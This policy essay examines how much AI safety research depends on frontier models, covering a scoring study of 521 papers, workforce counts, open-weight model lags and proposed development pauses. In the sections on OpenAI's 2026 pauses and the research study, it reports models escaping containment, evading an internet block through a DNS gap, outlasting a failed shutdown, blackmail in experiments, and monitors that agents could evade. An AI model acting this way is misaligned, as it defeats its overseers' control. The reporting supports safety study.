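Flynn's data, which end before the pandemic, give the best evidence that people were avoiding the United States. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start a doctorate there, and the drop was larger among those from top universities. They became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries but no more likely to enroll in China, so Chinese recruitment is a poor explanation. Those who had already graduated in the United States became 4 percent less likely to take their first job there. A rise in jobs in other English-speaking countries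 accounts for only about a quarter of that change, so Chinese recruitment is harder to rule out for this group.

More recent departures have additional causes. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong (CNN, 2025) counted at least 85 scientists who had left the United States for Chinese institutions since the start of 2024. More than half of them left in 2025, when the White House was trying to cut research budgets. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent departures so far in 2026. Both counts cover notable people and have no comparison group, and the China Initiative had ended two years before the first of these scientists left.

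### More movement than among stem cell scientists

Emigration among stem cell scientists did not clearly rise under the Bush rule. Far more Chinese-origin scientists left the US, and their departures accelerated over several years. Those who left were still a very small share of all Chinese-American scientists, as Xie and colleagues point out, although 61 percent of those surveyed had thought about leaving. Jia's team found only suggestive evidence that group heads with Chinese co-authors emigrated more than others.

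Personal legal risk is the most likely reason for the difference. A stem cell scientist who charged an experiment to the wrong account put the university's federal funding at risk, whereas a scientist who left a Chinese post off a grant form could be arrested. In Xie's survey, fear strongly predicted both avoiding grants and considering a move abroad, after adjusting for field, rank and other characteristics. Federal grant holders, who must fill in the disclosure forms, were also more likely than others to consider leaving.

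China was also actively recruiting Chinese-origin scientists, many of whom had family there, while few stem cell scientists had a comparable country to go to. Changing research topics could not free Chinese-origin scientists from suspicion based on their ancestry, whereas a biologist could avoid the Bush rule by switching to mouse cells. The students who turned away from American universities from 2016 had no grant forms to fill out incorrectly, so legal risk can't explain their choice.

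## How far AI safety research depends on frontier models

In the earlier cases, the harm to research depended on how badly scientists needed what the government had restricted. A limit on frontier AI models would also affect safety researchers unequally, because some of their work may need the most capable models and some may need only older models or none. AI companies and their critics have argued for years, mostly without data, about how much safety research needs frontier models.

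### The argument for working at the frontier

The fullest statement of the companies' view is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the need to do safety research on frontier systems is a major reason it exists. It argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so nobody could study them earlier. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods behave as models grow, because the models they most want to make safe don't exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work with large models could provide convincing evidence of the danger.

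Anthropic conceded that such research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but judged that working far behind the frontier would slow vital research dramatically. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which all favor going faster. The company's interest makes evidence from other sources more valuable, though it doesn't make the company's reasons wrong.

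Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023. He called the separation of safety from capabilities "a false dichotomy" and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. This is weak evidence that the work needed those models, because a company's safety staff naturally study its newest products, and Altman didn't say whether older ones would have given the same results.

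An essay against an AI pause, from the same year, argued that engineers make complex systems safe by repeatedly testing and correcting them. A pause would limit safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the essay described as fairly well aligned already, so they would have little left to correct. The essay also likened a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They produced mostly theory, and the essay dismissed most of it as irrelevant to modern systems. This comparison gives the argument some support, but very few people worked on AI safety before 2020, which could also explain the modest results.

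### The argument for more time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in Time in 2023 that progress in capabilities was "running vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has similarly argued that capabilities grow exponentially or faster while safety research advances at a steady pace at best, so the gap keeps widening. If they are right, safety research is limited mainly by a lack of time.

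Neither argument requires old models to be good enough for all safety research. Many people who want slower development also believe that they are, and think researchers have plenty to do with theory and models as old as GPT-2. Others want a pause mainly so that society can decide what to do about very powerful AI, and researchers' access to models matters little to them.

A common reply is that the extra time from a delay might not be useful. *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help* describes one version of this argument and rejects it. In that version, capability research is slower now than it would be later, when researchers will have more computing power, so postponing it could lead to a sudden spurt with too little time to study each new system. The essay against a pause quantified the same worry. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every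 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold during a ten-year pause, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. The size of that jump would depend on whether the limit also covered chips and on how gradually governments lifted it.

### Whether the holders have changed their minds

Sam Bowman, who led safety research at Anthropic, reaffirmed the company's view in *The Checklist* in 2024, writing that its ability to do safety work depended largely on its access to frontier technology. He considered staying close to the frontier, within safety constraints, perhaps the company's top priority for the period ahead.

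Anthropic said in 2023 that it had at first kept Claude for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By December 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in a comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Some critics accuse the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier, while others dispute that it made one.

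OpenAI hasn't changed its position either. In a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wants to learn from releasing models step by step rather than from theory alone, and it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. Altman's tone has become graver. He told Axios in September (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", but also that much more capable ones were coming soon.

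MIRI, the institute most closely associated with theoretical safety research, wound down that work in 2024 and turned to advocacy. The essay against a pause treats MIRI's admission that its research had failed as evidence that theory doesn't work without advanced models. But an institute that thinks time is running out could also give up slow research to campaign for more time.

### Scoring 521 pieces of safety research

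A 2026 study tested both views against the published record. It used three yearly reviews of technical AI safety research to collect 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 by how much each one's central result depended on frontier models, and could not score the other 44. The table gives the results for the 477, and for the 96 of these in the top quarter by citations per year.

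| Score | What the central result needed | All 477 | 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No AI model, or only non-frontier ones | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the result also held below the frontier | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | Frontier capabilities or access | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Of the 307 contributions in the top row, 59 scored 1, including a mathematical definition of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The other 248 scored 2, including a training method that its developers tested on Llama 2 and two older, specialized models.

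An experiment in which AI agents could resort to blackmail scored 3. It included the newest models of 2025, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, also resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of the main trials. Only 13 contributions scored 4. In one of them, OpenAI used its then-unreleased o1 model in work on teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

Stronger models helped in a third of the cases. These results contradict both the claim that safety research generally needs frontier models and the claim that stronger models contribute little.

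The most cited work depended more on strong models. The most cited group included 14 percent of the contributions that needed no frontier model, 29 percent of those that stronger models helped, and 7 of the 13 that needed a frontier model. Companies that build frontier models took part in 36 percent of all contributions whose authors' employers were known, and in 52 percent of the most cited ones. Access to the best models may have led to more important discoveries, but a paper from a famous company about its newest model also attracts readers regardless of its quality, and citation counts can't be used to distinguish these two effects.

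Even at those companies, 47 percent of the scored contributions did not need a frontier model. Their staff could presumably have used one, so lack of access doesn't explain that figure.

### Evaluations, interpretability and theory

The scores behind these averages differ widely between kinds of safety research. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, were the only subfield with a median score of 3, and 62.5 percent of evaluation contributions had that score. An older model might help researchers develop a test of whether a new model can break into computer systems, but they have to run the test on the new model to find out.

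Control and monitoring had the highest share of frontier-dependent work of any subfield, at 8.9 percent. Researchers in this subfield design ways to supervise an AI system that might be working against its users. Tests on a model too weak to get around the supervision can't show whether that supervision would stop a stronger model.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Of their 104 contributions, 86.5 percent needed no frontier model, partly because the methods depend more on access to a model's internal values than on how capable the model is. All 43 theory contributions scored 1 or 2.

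Interpretability and theory make up 31 percent of the sample, so they affect the overall result considerably. Without them, 174 of 330 contributions, or 53 percent, needed no frontier model. The overall figure of 64.4 percent is therefore a poor guide for an organization that mainly does evaluations or a funder whose portfolio has a different mix.

The study concludes that most safety research could continue during a pause in frontier development, but that a pause could slow evaluations, control research, and work on supervising systems that outperform people. Some of the lost evaluations would be less urgent, because the models they would have tested would not exist. They would still be urgent if a limit stopped outsiders from studying new models while companies kept building them in private.

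### Models that were recently at the frontier

The study compared each contribution with the best models of its own time, and the frontier moved quickly. The blackmail experiment counted DeepSeek-R1 as a non-frontier model, but according to Raschka, R1 came out in January 2025, only 130 days after a public closed model first reached its level. A May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 on the general capabilities index of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, while GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scores 126. If development everywhere had stopped at GPT-4, researchers would have had no R1 to test.

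This makes the study much better evidence about doing research with models somewhat behind an advancing frontier than about halting frontier development. Some of the research would have been possible after a long halt, since it used no models or very old ones. But a score of 2 or 3 in 2025 doesn't show that models from 2022 would have been enough.

The changes over time support this distinction. The share of contributions that needed no frontier model fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, then stayed about the same. The author thinks the arrival of capable chat models may explain the fall. If so, an advance in capabilities made a new kind of safety research possible, which people could then continue on models that were no longer the best.

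The share of contributions that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the 2025 figure represents five contributions and the 2023 figure at most eight.

The scale also underweights one of Anthropic's reasons, which is that researchers have to test a safety method on small, medium and very large models to learn how it changes as models grow. If the method also works on the smaller models, the paper will usually score 3, even if its main purpose was to find out what happens in the largest ones. The largest models' contribution to a paper that scores 3 can therefore range from making a demonstration slightly more convincing to providing the information a developer most needed.

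### Doubtful scores and missing work

The author scored ten contributions by hand and agreed with the AI model on five. The other five disagreements were all between scores 2 and 3, and the model gave the higher score in four of them. The model therefore put three more of the ten in the "helped" category than the author did. If it made the same error across the whole sample, almost no contributions would belong in that category. Ten contributions are far too few to correct the 32.9 percent figure, but they show how uncertain it is.

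The low share of frontier-dependent work is more reliable. When the author had the model rescore 100 contributions under instructions that favored the frontier view, five scored 4, compared with none under the standard instructions. Even if all 44 contributions that the model could not score depended on frontier models, the share would be only 11 percent of all 521.

The research missing from the reviews is a bigger problem. The reviews cover only part of the field, and they can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers are most likely to use models that nobody else has. They also leave out projects that researchers never started because they had no access to frontier models. A university group that could afford only small models would have chosen questions those models could answer, and its papers would then count as evidence that small models were enough. Publication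 counts left out abandoned stem cell projects in the same way.

The scores don't measure the value of the research either. A theory paper that nobody can apply counts as much as a method that every developer adopts. The two sides disagree about the value of theory, and someone who thinks the early theory failed won't be reassured to learn that theorists can keep working without frontier models. The study is also purely descriptive, as its author stresses, so it can't show what would have happened to the field if capabilities had advanced more slowly.

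### AI models as research workers

Safety researchers increasingly use models as research tools as well as studying them. In the study's sample, researchers used models for much of the scoring, classifying and data generation, and the study's author used one to read more than 500 contributions. A researcher who doesn't need to study a frontier model may still want one to write code, run experiments or check proofs. The four-point scale counts this help only where it strengthened a particular result, and the sample ends in 2025.

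Theory needed models least of any subfield, but it could gain a great deal from them. One researcher argued in May 2026 that near-superhuman AI mathematics was likely by early 2027 and would help safety more than capabilities. The researcher knew of almost nobody building the tools to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. If that is right, a lack of tools would limit theory as well as any lack of access to models.

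Faster research could also help capabilities research more than safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities researchers get clearer feedback and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is rough, and its author spent about a week on it. The paper recommends that companies give safety researchers privileged access to their models, which could preserve some of the benefit to safety research if general release were limited.

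*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports using AI in safety research but expects no separate period in which AI scientists solve the problem before companies deploy powerful agents widely. It also expects that safety will require many layers of defense rather than one brilliant idea. Some safety researchers also argue that any system able to take over all their work would be dangerous, so they would have to make it trustworthy first. These objections weaken the case for racing to build an AI that solves alignment, but not the case for using today's best models as assistants.

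### The safety workforce

About 620 people, in full-time equivalents, were working on technical AI safety and about 490 on policy, governance and advocacy, according to a September 2025 count. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical figure had grown by about 21 percent a year, and at that rate would reach roughly 750 by autumn 2026. The table groups the technical organizations in the count by type.

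| Employer | People (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies building leading models | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, startups, training programs and others | 350 | 56% |

The count is rough. Its author found the organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, put its technical staff at about 18 rather than the 10 listed, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The count also leaves out people who do safety research without calling it that. Other problems inflate the count. It lists one nonprofit twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and some of the policy institutes it includes employ many people who work on other subjects.

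The figure for companies looks particularly low. They employed 15 percent of the people in the count but took part in 36 percent of the contributions in the study of frontier dependence. Part of the gap comes from joint papers, which the study credits to the companies even if most authors work elsewhere. Company researchers may also publish more because they have better models and more computing power, or the count may have missed many of them.

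Funding depends largely on the employer. AI companies fund their own safety staff, so those researchers depend on the same business for their jobs and their access to models. The British government funds AISI. The rest of the field relies on donations, research grants and, for startups such as the interpretability company Goodfire, investors and customers. Most technical safety researchers in the count work outside the companies that build frontier models and can use those models only on terms the companies set.

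Some researchers would give up inside access voluntarily. In 2026, people in the field debated whether safety staff should leave the companies, and at least one person had moved from Anthropic to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. Critics argued that much company safety work hides bad behavior in released products without fixing its causes. A member of OpenAI's alignment team replied that people who make things worse now in the hope of a better future usually just make things worse. If the critics are right, counting the people and papers at AI companies overstates how much useful research depends on those companies.

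Besides models and researchers, the field is also short of program managers, operations staff and founders. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support the field, describe the shortage of people in these roles as one of its largest talent gaps. More time or better models would not by themselves fill those roles.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers outside the companies can download open-weight models and use them without permission. How well these replace frontier models depends partly on how far behind they are. Raschka compares models on a common scale and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI look at cybersecurity, which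 matters for research on what a model could do if it attacked computer systems.

| Source and date | Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
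| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The differences come partly from when people measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. GLM-5.3 came out in August with a cybersecurity score that closed models had reached in April, so it was about four months behind at release and six or seven by October. For a researcher who needs a model today, the relevant gap is the current one, which is longer than the gap at release.

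The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one is Amazon Ergo. A laboratory that can't use Chinese models for legal or security reasons is therefore about six months behind the frontier instead of three. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, found it significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

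AISI's figures suggest that the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured earlier. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed ones that the public can use. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so outside researchers may be further behind company staff than his figures suggest.

A lag of three to seven months is short compared with a typical research project. If a behavior depends only on a model's general ability, outsiders should soon be able to study it. OpenAI's work on reasoning about safety rules scored 4 in the study because it needed o1 in 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 gave outsiders an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025. The delay matters more for evaluations, which have to find dangerous abilities before or soon after a company releases a model.

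### What outside researchers can do with them

For some purposes, an open-weight model is better than a stronger closed one. Customers of a closed model usually see only its answers. With the weights, researchers can read and change every internal value, which interpretability work requires. They can also train a model to have a particular flaw, such as lying about its goals, and test whether their methods detect it. They can keep the same version for years, so others can repeat the experiment.

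Open weights don't reveal how a model acquired its behavior. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers who want to trace a behavior to its origin need models whose developers also publish the data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin among these. It places Kimi and GLM, the leaders in the comparisons above, among the models whose developers publish only the weights.

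Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need 1.1 terabytes of memory just to load, which is more than most university groups have on their AI chips. Many could rent the equipment, but changing the model requires more computing power than using it.

Open-weight models are weaker substitutes when used to do research tasks. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including coding, data analysis and research design. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks but fell short on those that needed broader judgment. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined ones. The test was small, with one attempt per task, but the difference looks larger than a lag of three or four months would suggest.

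An open-weight model can't replace a closed one when researchers are studying the closed model itself. An experiment on Kimi can't show whether OpenAI's safety training works or how Claude behaves with customers. Researchers therefore often use both types, much as stem cell scientists compared iPS cells with embryonic ones. In the study of frontier dependence, 64 percent of the contributions that used identifiable models combined open and closed ones, and 26 percent used only open ones. Among the most cited contributions, 72 percent combined the two and 13 percent used only open models.

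## Limits on AI development, tried and proposed

A limit on AI development can restrict the training of new models, access to finished models, computing hardware, or the publication of results. Each type would hurt different safety researchers. By the end of 2026, companies and governments had tried some version of all four, mostly for short periods or with a narrow scope, and people inside and outside the companies had proposed much broader limits.

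### Four kinds of limit

| Limit on | A case already tried | Safety researchers who lose most | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | Company staff who study unreleased models | All existing models |
| Access | Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Outside evaluators, and outsiders who test ways to supervise AI | Older closed models and open-weight ones |
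| Hardware | US controls on chip exports to China | Groups that train or modify large models | Models that others run for them |
| Publication | Companies' handling of AI findings in cryptography | Outsiders who need the details to repeat or extend an experiment | Whatever they can find themselves |

Safety researchers lose nothing on the day a training limit begins, but their loss grows as the next models fail to appear. Company staff notice first because they normally see new models before anyone else. Meanwhile, existing models get cheaper to run. At the rate assumed in the 2023 essay against an AI pause, an experiment that costs $160,000 today would cost $10,000 in ten years, and many more university groups could afford it. The drawback, according to the essay, is that cheaper computing also lets an old model try many ideas and check its own work, so its abilities would keep growing during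 a pause.

When an AI company limits access to a model, its own researchers can still use it, but most others cannot. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, these organizations were supposed to use it to secure their own software. That purpose favors companies with software to defend over a university group that studies deception. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is a short wait for most research, but outsiders studying how well the strongest model can attack computer systems may end up testing the weaker one.

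Selective release has since spread. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to chosen partners first. A company can also withdraw access it has granted. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* mentions researchers who had lost their limited access under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, though this account is second-hand. Losing access is a real risk for anyone planning a year-long project on a closed model.

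The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. The usual evidence for their effect on research comes from one company, DeepSeek. It trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, and its engineers developed many ways to save computing power. The controls may have pushed them toward this work, but companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper training. The lag of Chinese models is also inconclusive, because nobody knows how large it would have been with unlimited chips. A better test would compare Chinese developers with others of similar size and skill, before and after October 2022.

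Chip controls could also affect safety researchers in America and Europe. The best models they can download are Chinese, so controls that slowed Chinese companies would leave outside researchers with weaker models to study.

Of the limits on AI development, those on publication are the least developed. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser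 supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

The companies' approach protects people who rely on the affected systems. It also keeps outside safety researchers from examining some of the clearest examples of what advanced models can do.

### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI slowed its work twice in the following months. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and two news reports, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In reinforcement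 learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

| | Announced August 18 | September 20 to October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that the upcoming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | A research model got around a block on internet access |
| Stopped | Reinforcement learning on models due for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date; many jobs using Astra | Training, evaluations, and any use of tools by the most capable models |
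| Continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tests of the company's defenses |
| Safety research | First in line for new secure computing environments | Evaluations stopped too |

The priority for safety research in August was the closest thing to an exemption in either pause. Safety researchers needed this priority because many jobs could not restart until OpenAI had moved them to better isolated environments. Astra poses the same risk when it writes and runs code, whether a researcher wants to find its flaws or improve its test scores. A security pause therefore differs from a limit on training alone, which would leave researchers free to use existing models.

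The September pause affected safety research more directly, because OpenAI stopped evaluations of its most capable models. Evaluations depend on frontier models more than most safety research does. The pause lasted at most 11 days, so it probably delayed this work without preventing much of it.

The incident behind the second pause began when the model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff were supposed to pause an activity unless they established within 30 minutes that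 such an alert was false.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and the exercise also uncovered one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Because the pause covered tool use by the most capable models, OpenAI must have either made an exception for these tests or used weaker agents. An exception would mean the company needed its strongest models to decide when it was safe to use them again. Weaker agents would have made the test less convincing, since they might miss flaws that a stronger model could find.

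OpenAI planned a new run with better alignment rather than resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. By November it could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

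### Whether staff and computing power moved to safety

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the August pause in an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The blog thezvi quotes him saying, "We've shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research," but also to new monitoring systems. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* adds that researchers moved too.

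OpenAI's announcement gives a figure only for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If an evaluation uses 1,000 chips, the monitors need roughly another 200. This extra computing power goes toward working more safely, but it isn't an increase in alignment research. Monitoring would also use more computing power if OpenAI ran more capabilities research, so a larger "safety" budget could simply mean that the company was doing more research overall.

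OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is a reason to want exact numbers. In 2023 OpenAI promised this new safety team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the commitment.

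The 2026 shift is more believable in some ways. The paused runs must have freed some chips. OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before it started its largest run, so it had a commercial reason to gather that evidence. But customers compete for the same chips. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

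Some internet users doubted the motive for OpenAI's August pause, commenting that outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its growth, and its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The later incident reports make the safety explanation more plausible, because a company has little reason to invent failures of its own shutdown system.

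The first pause also had little effect on what customers could buy. Altman still expected new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. Astra was on the market by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement.

### Limits proposed by people at AI companies

OpenAI slowed its AI development on its own in August. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two companies had reported similar incidents, though Anthropic's models had reached the internet because staff accidentally gave them access. Each company judged its own safeguards without having to convince anyone else.

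In September Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Anthropic had written that a pause would have to be international and cover the whole industry, since otherwise one company could overtake the rest. Companies can't easily meet that condition by themselves. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Agreements among rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, whatever the companies' reasons, so a coordinated pause would probably need the government's approval.

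More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and the industry to pace "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI. The companies also signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asks governments to help build tools that could slow such development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

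A limit on automated research would create a problem for safety researchers that a limit on model size would not, because an agent that can run safety experiments can usually run capabilities experiments too. Applying the same limit to both would slow safety research along with the capabilities research that safety researchers are trying to catch up with. If the rule treated them differently, someone would have to check which kind of experiment each agent was running.

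Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI scientist, proposed limits partly because one safety method may be becoming less useful. Researchers can often detect a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to The Rundown AI, Pachocki is concerned that this works less well as models mix reasoning with tool use, learn to game oversight, or stop reasoning in readable form. If he is right, newer models are not always better for safety research, because some methods may work best on current models. But his essay does not specify a numerical trigger for a pause, how long it would last, or how it would be enforced.

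OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, makes the more definite proposal that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The eventual goal is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that AI developers can't yet make their arguments as rigorous as those industries do, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

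OpenAI's proposal would give safety researchers more influence than an exemption would, because training would depend on their results. Under an exemption, they could keep working, but training could continue without them. The proposal gives a company in a hurry a reason to hire safety researchers, but also a reason to prefer those who find no problems, so it matters who reviews the documents. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner similarly sees pacing as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Axios notes that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment will affect how long companies are willing to wait.

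### A national or international moratorium

Another 2023 essay described the pause its author would choose if everyone shared his view of the risks. (He had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his spouse.) Governments around the world would stop improvements in general AI abilities beyond the best existing systems, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and development of new algorithms that could contribute significantly to those improvements. Development would resume in steps, each only after researchers had shown how to take it with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought the whole process could take decades.

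He also considered a national pause, in which a US law would ban training runs larger than those behind the best existing models. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips or algorithms, because it would signal to other countries that the danger was serious. But he expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next president would probably cancel it.

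| | Global pause | US law on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Studying existing models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training small models for safety experiments | Allowed if it doesn't advance general abilities | Allowed |
| New safety methods that also improve abilities | Possibly prohibited | Allowed |
| Condition for ending it | Negligible risk from the next step | A convincing scientific way to put bounds on the risks |

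The essay proposes no research licenses, special funding or guaranteed access to models. Its author thought people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the models of 2023, so the main provision for safety research was to leave those models available. Both versions would end only when safety research had made enough progress, but neither would provide the money or people for that research.

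The third row is the hardest to write into law. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the higher-rated ones, began largely as alignment research. It also turned erratic language models into useful assistants, which made them far more valuable. The essay against a pause cites such cases to argue that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. It predicts that governments would end up approving safety projects one by one to check whether they also advanced capabilities, and that these reviews would slow safety research as drug regulators slow medical research.

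The argument is strong against a ban on algorithms but weak against a limit on the size of training runs, because a size limit doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as safety research. However, companies under a size limit could still improve their models by retraining existing ones, giving them better tools or finding more efficient algorithms. Either government would have to choose between a simple rule with gaps and a broad rule with exemptions. Case-by-case exemptions have already caused long delays for researchers who work with dangerous pathogens.

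Including hardware would close the largest gap, but at a high economic cost. One reader of the essay thought a pause of more than ten years on chips would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the resulting job losses and stock market fall. Another replied that the damage depended on the details, because if governments required chips that could report how people used them, existing manufacturers could develop the technology and keep their lead.

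Another reader proposed relying on stigma instead of law. If the public came to see work on human-level AI as reckless, the stigma could drive away researchers, funders and suppliers, with fewer loopholes than a regulation. But moral disapproval is hard to limit to its intended targets, because safety researchers who experiment on the most capable models work in the same buildings, with the same equipment, as the people the public would be condemning.

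### Whether work would move to laxer places

The main objection to a partial pause is that it would move AI development to people who care less about safety. The essay against a pause assumes that some countries would refuse to join, since each could gain a great deal by continuing alone. It predicts that the least cautious researchers would join companies in those countries, and many could do so remotely. Illegal laboratories might also stay in the pausing country and rent computers abroad. Governments outside the agreement would invest more while they had a chance to catch up.

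The other essay raises the same concern about rules full of loopholes. People worried about the risks would obey the spirit of the rules and leave AI development, while others would race ahead. The world would then make less safety progress for each advance in capabilities.

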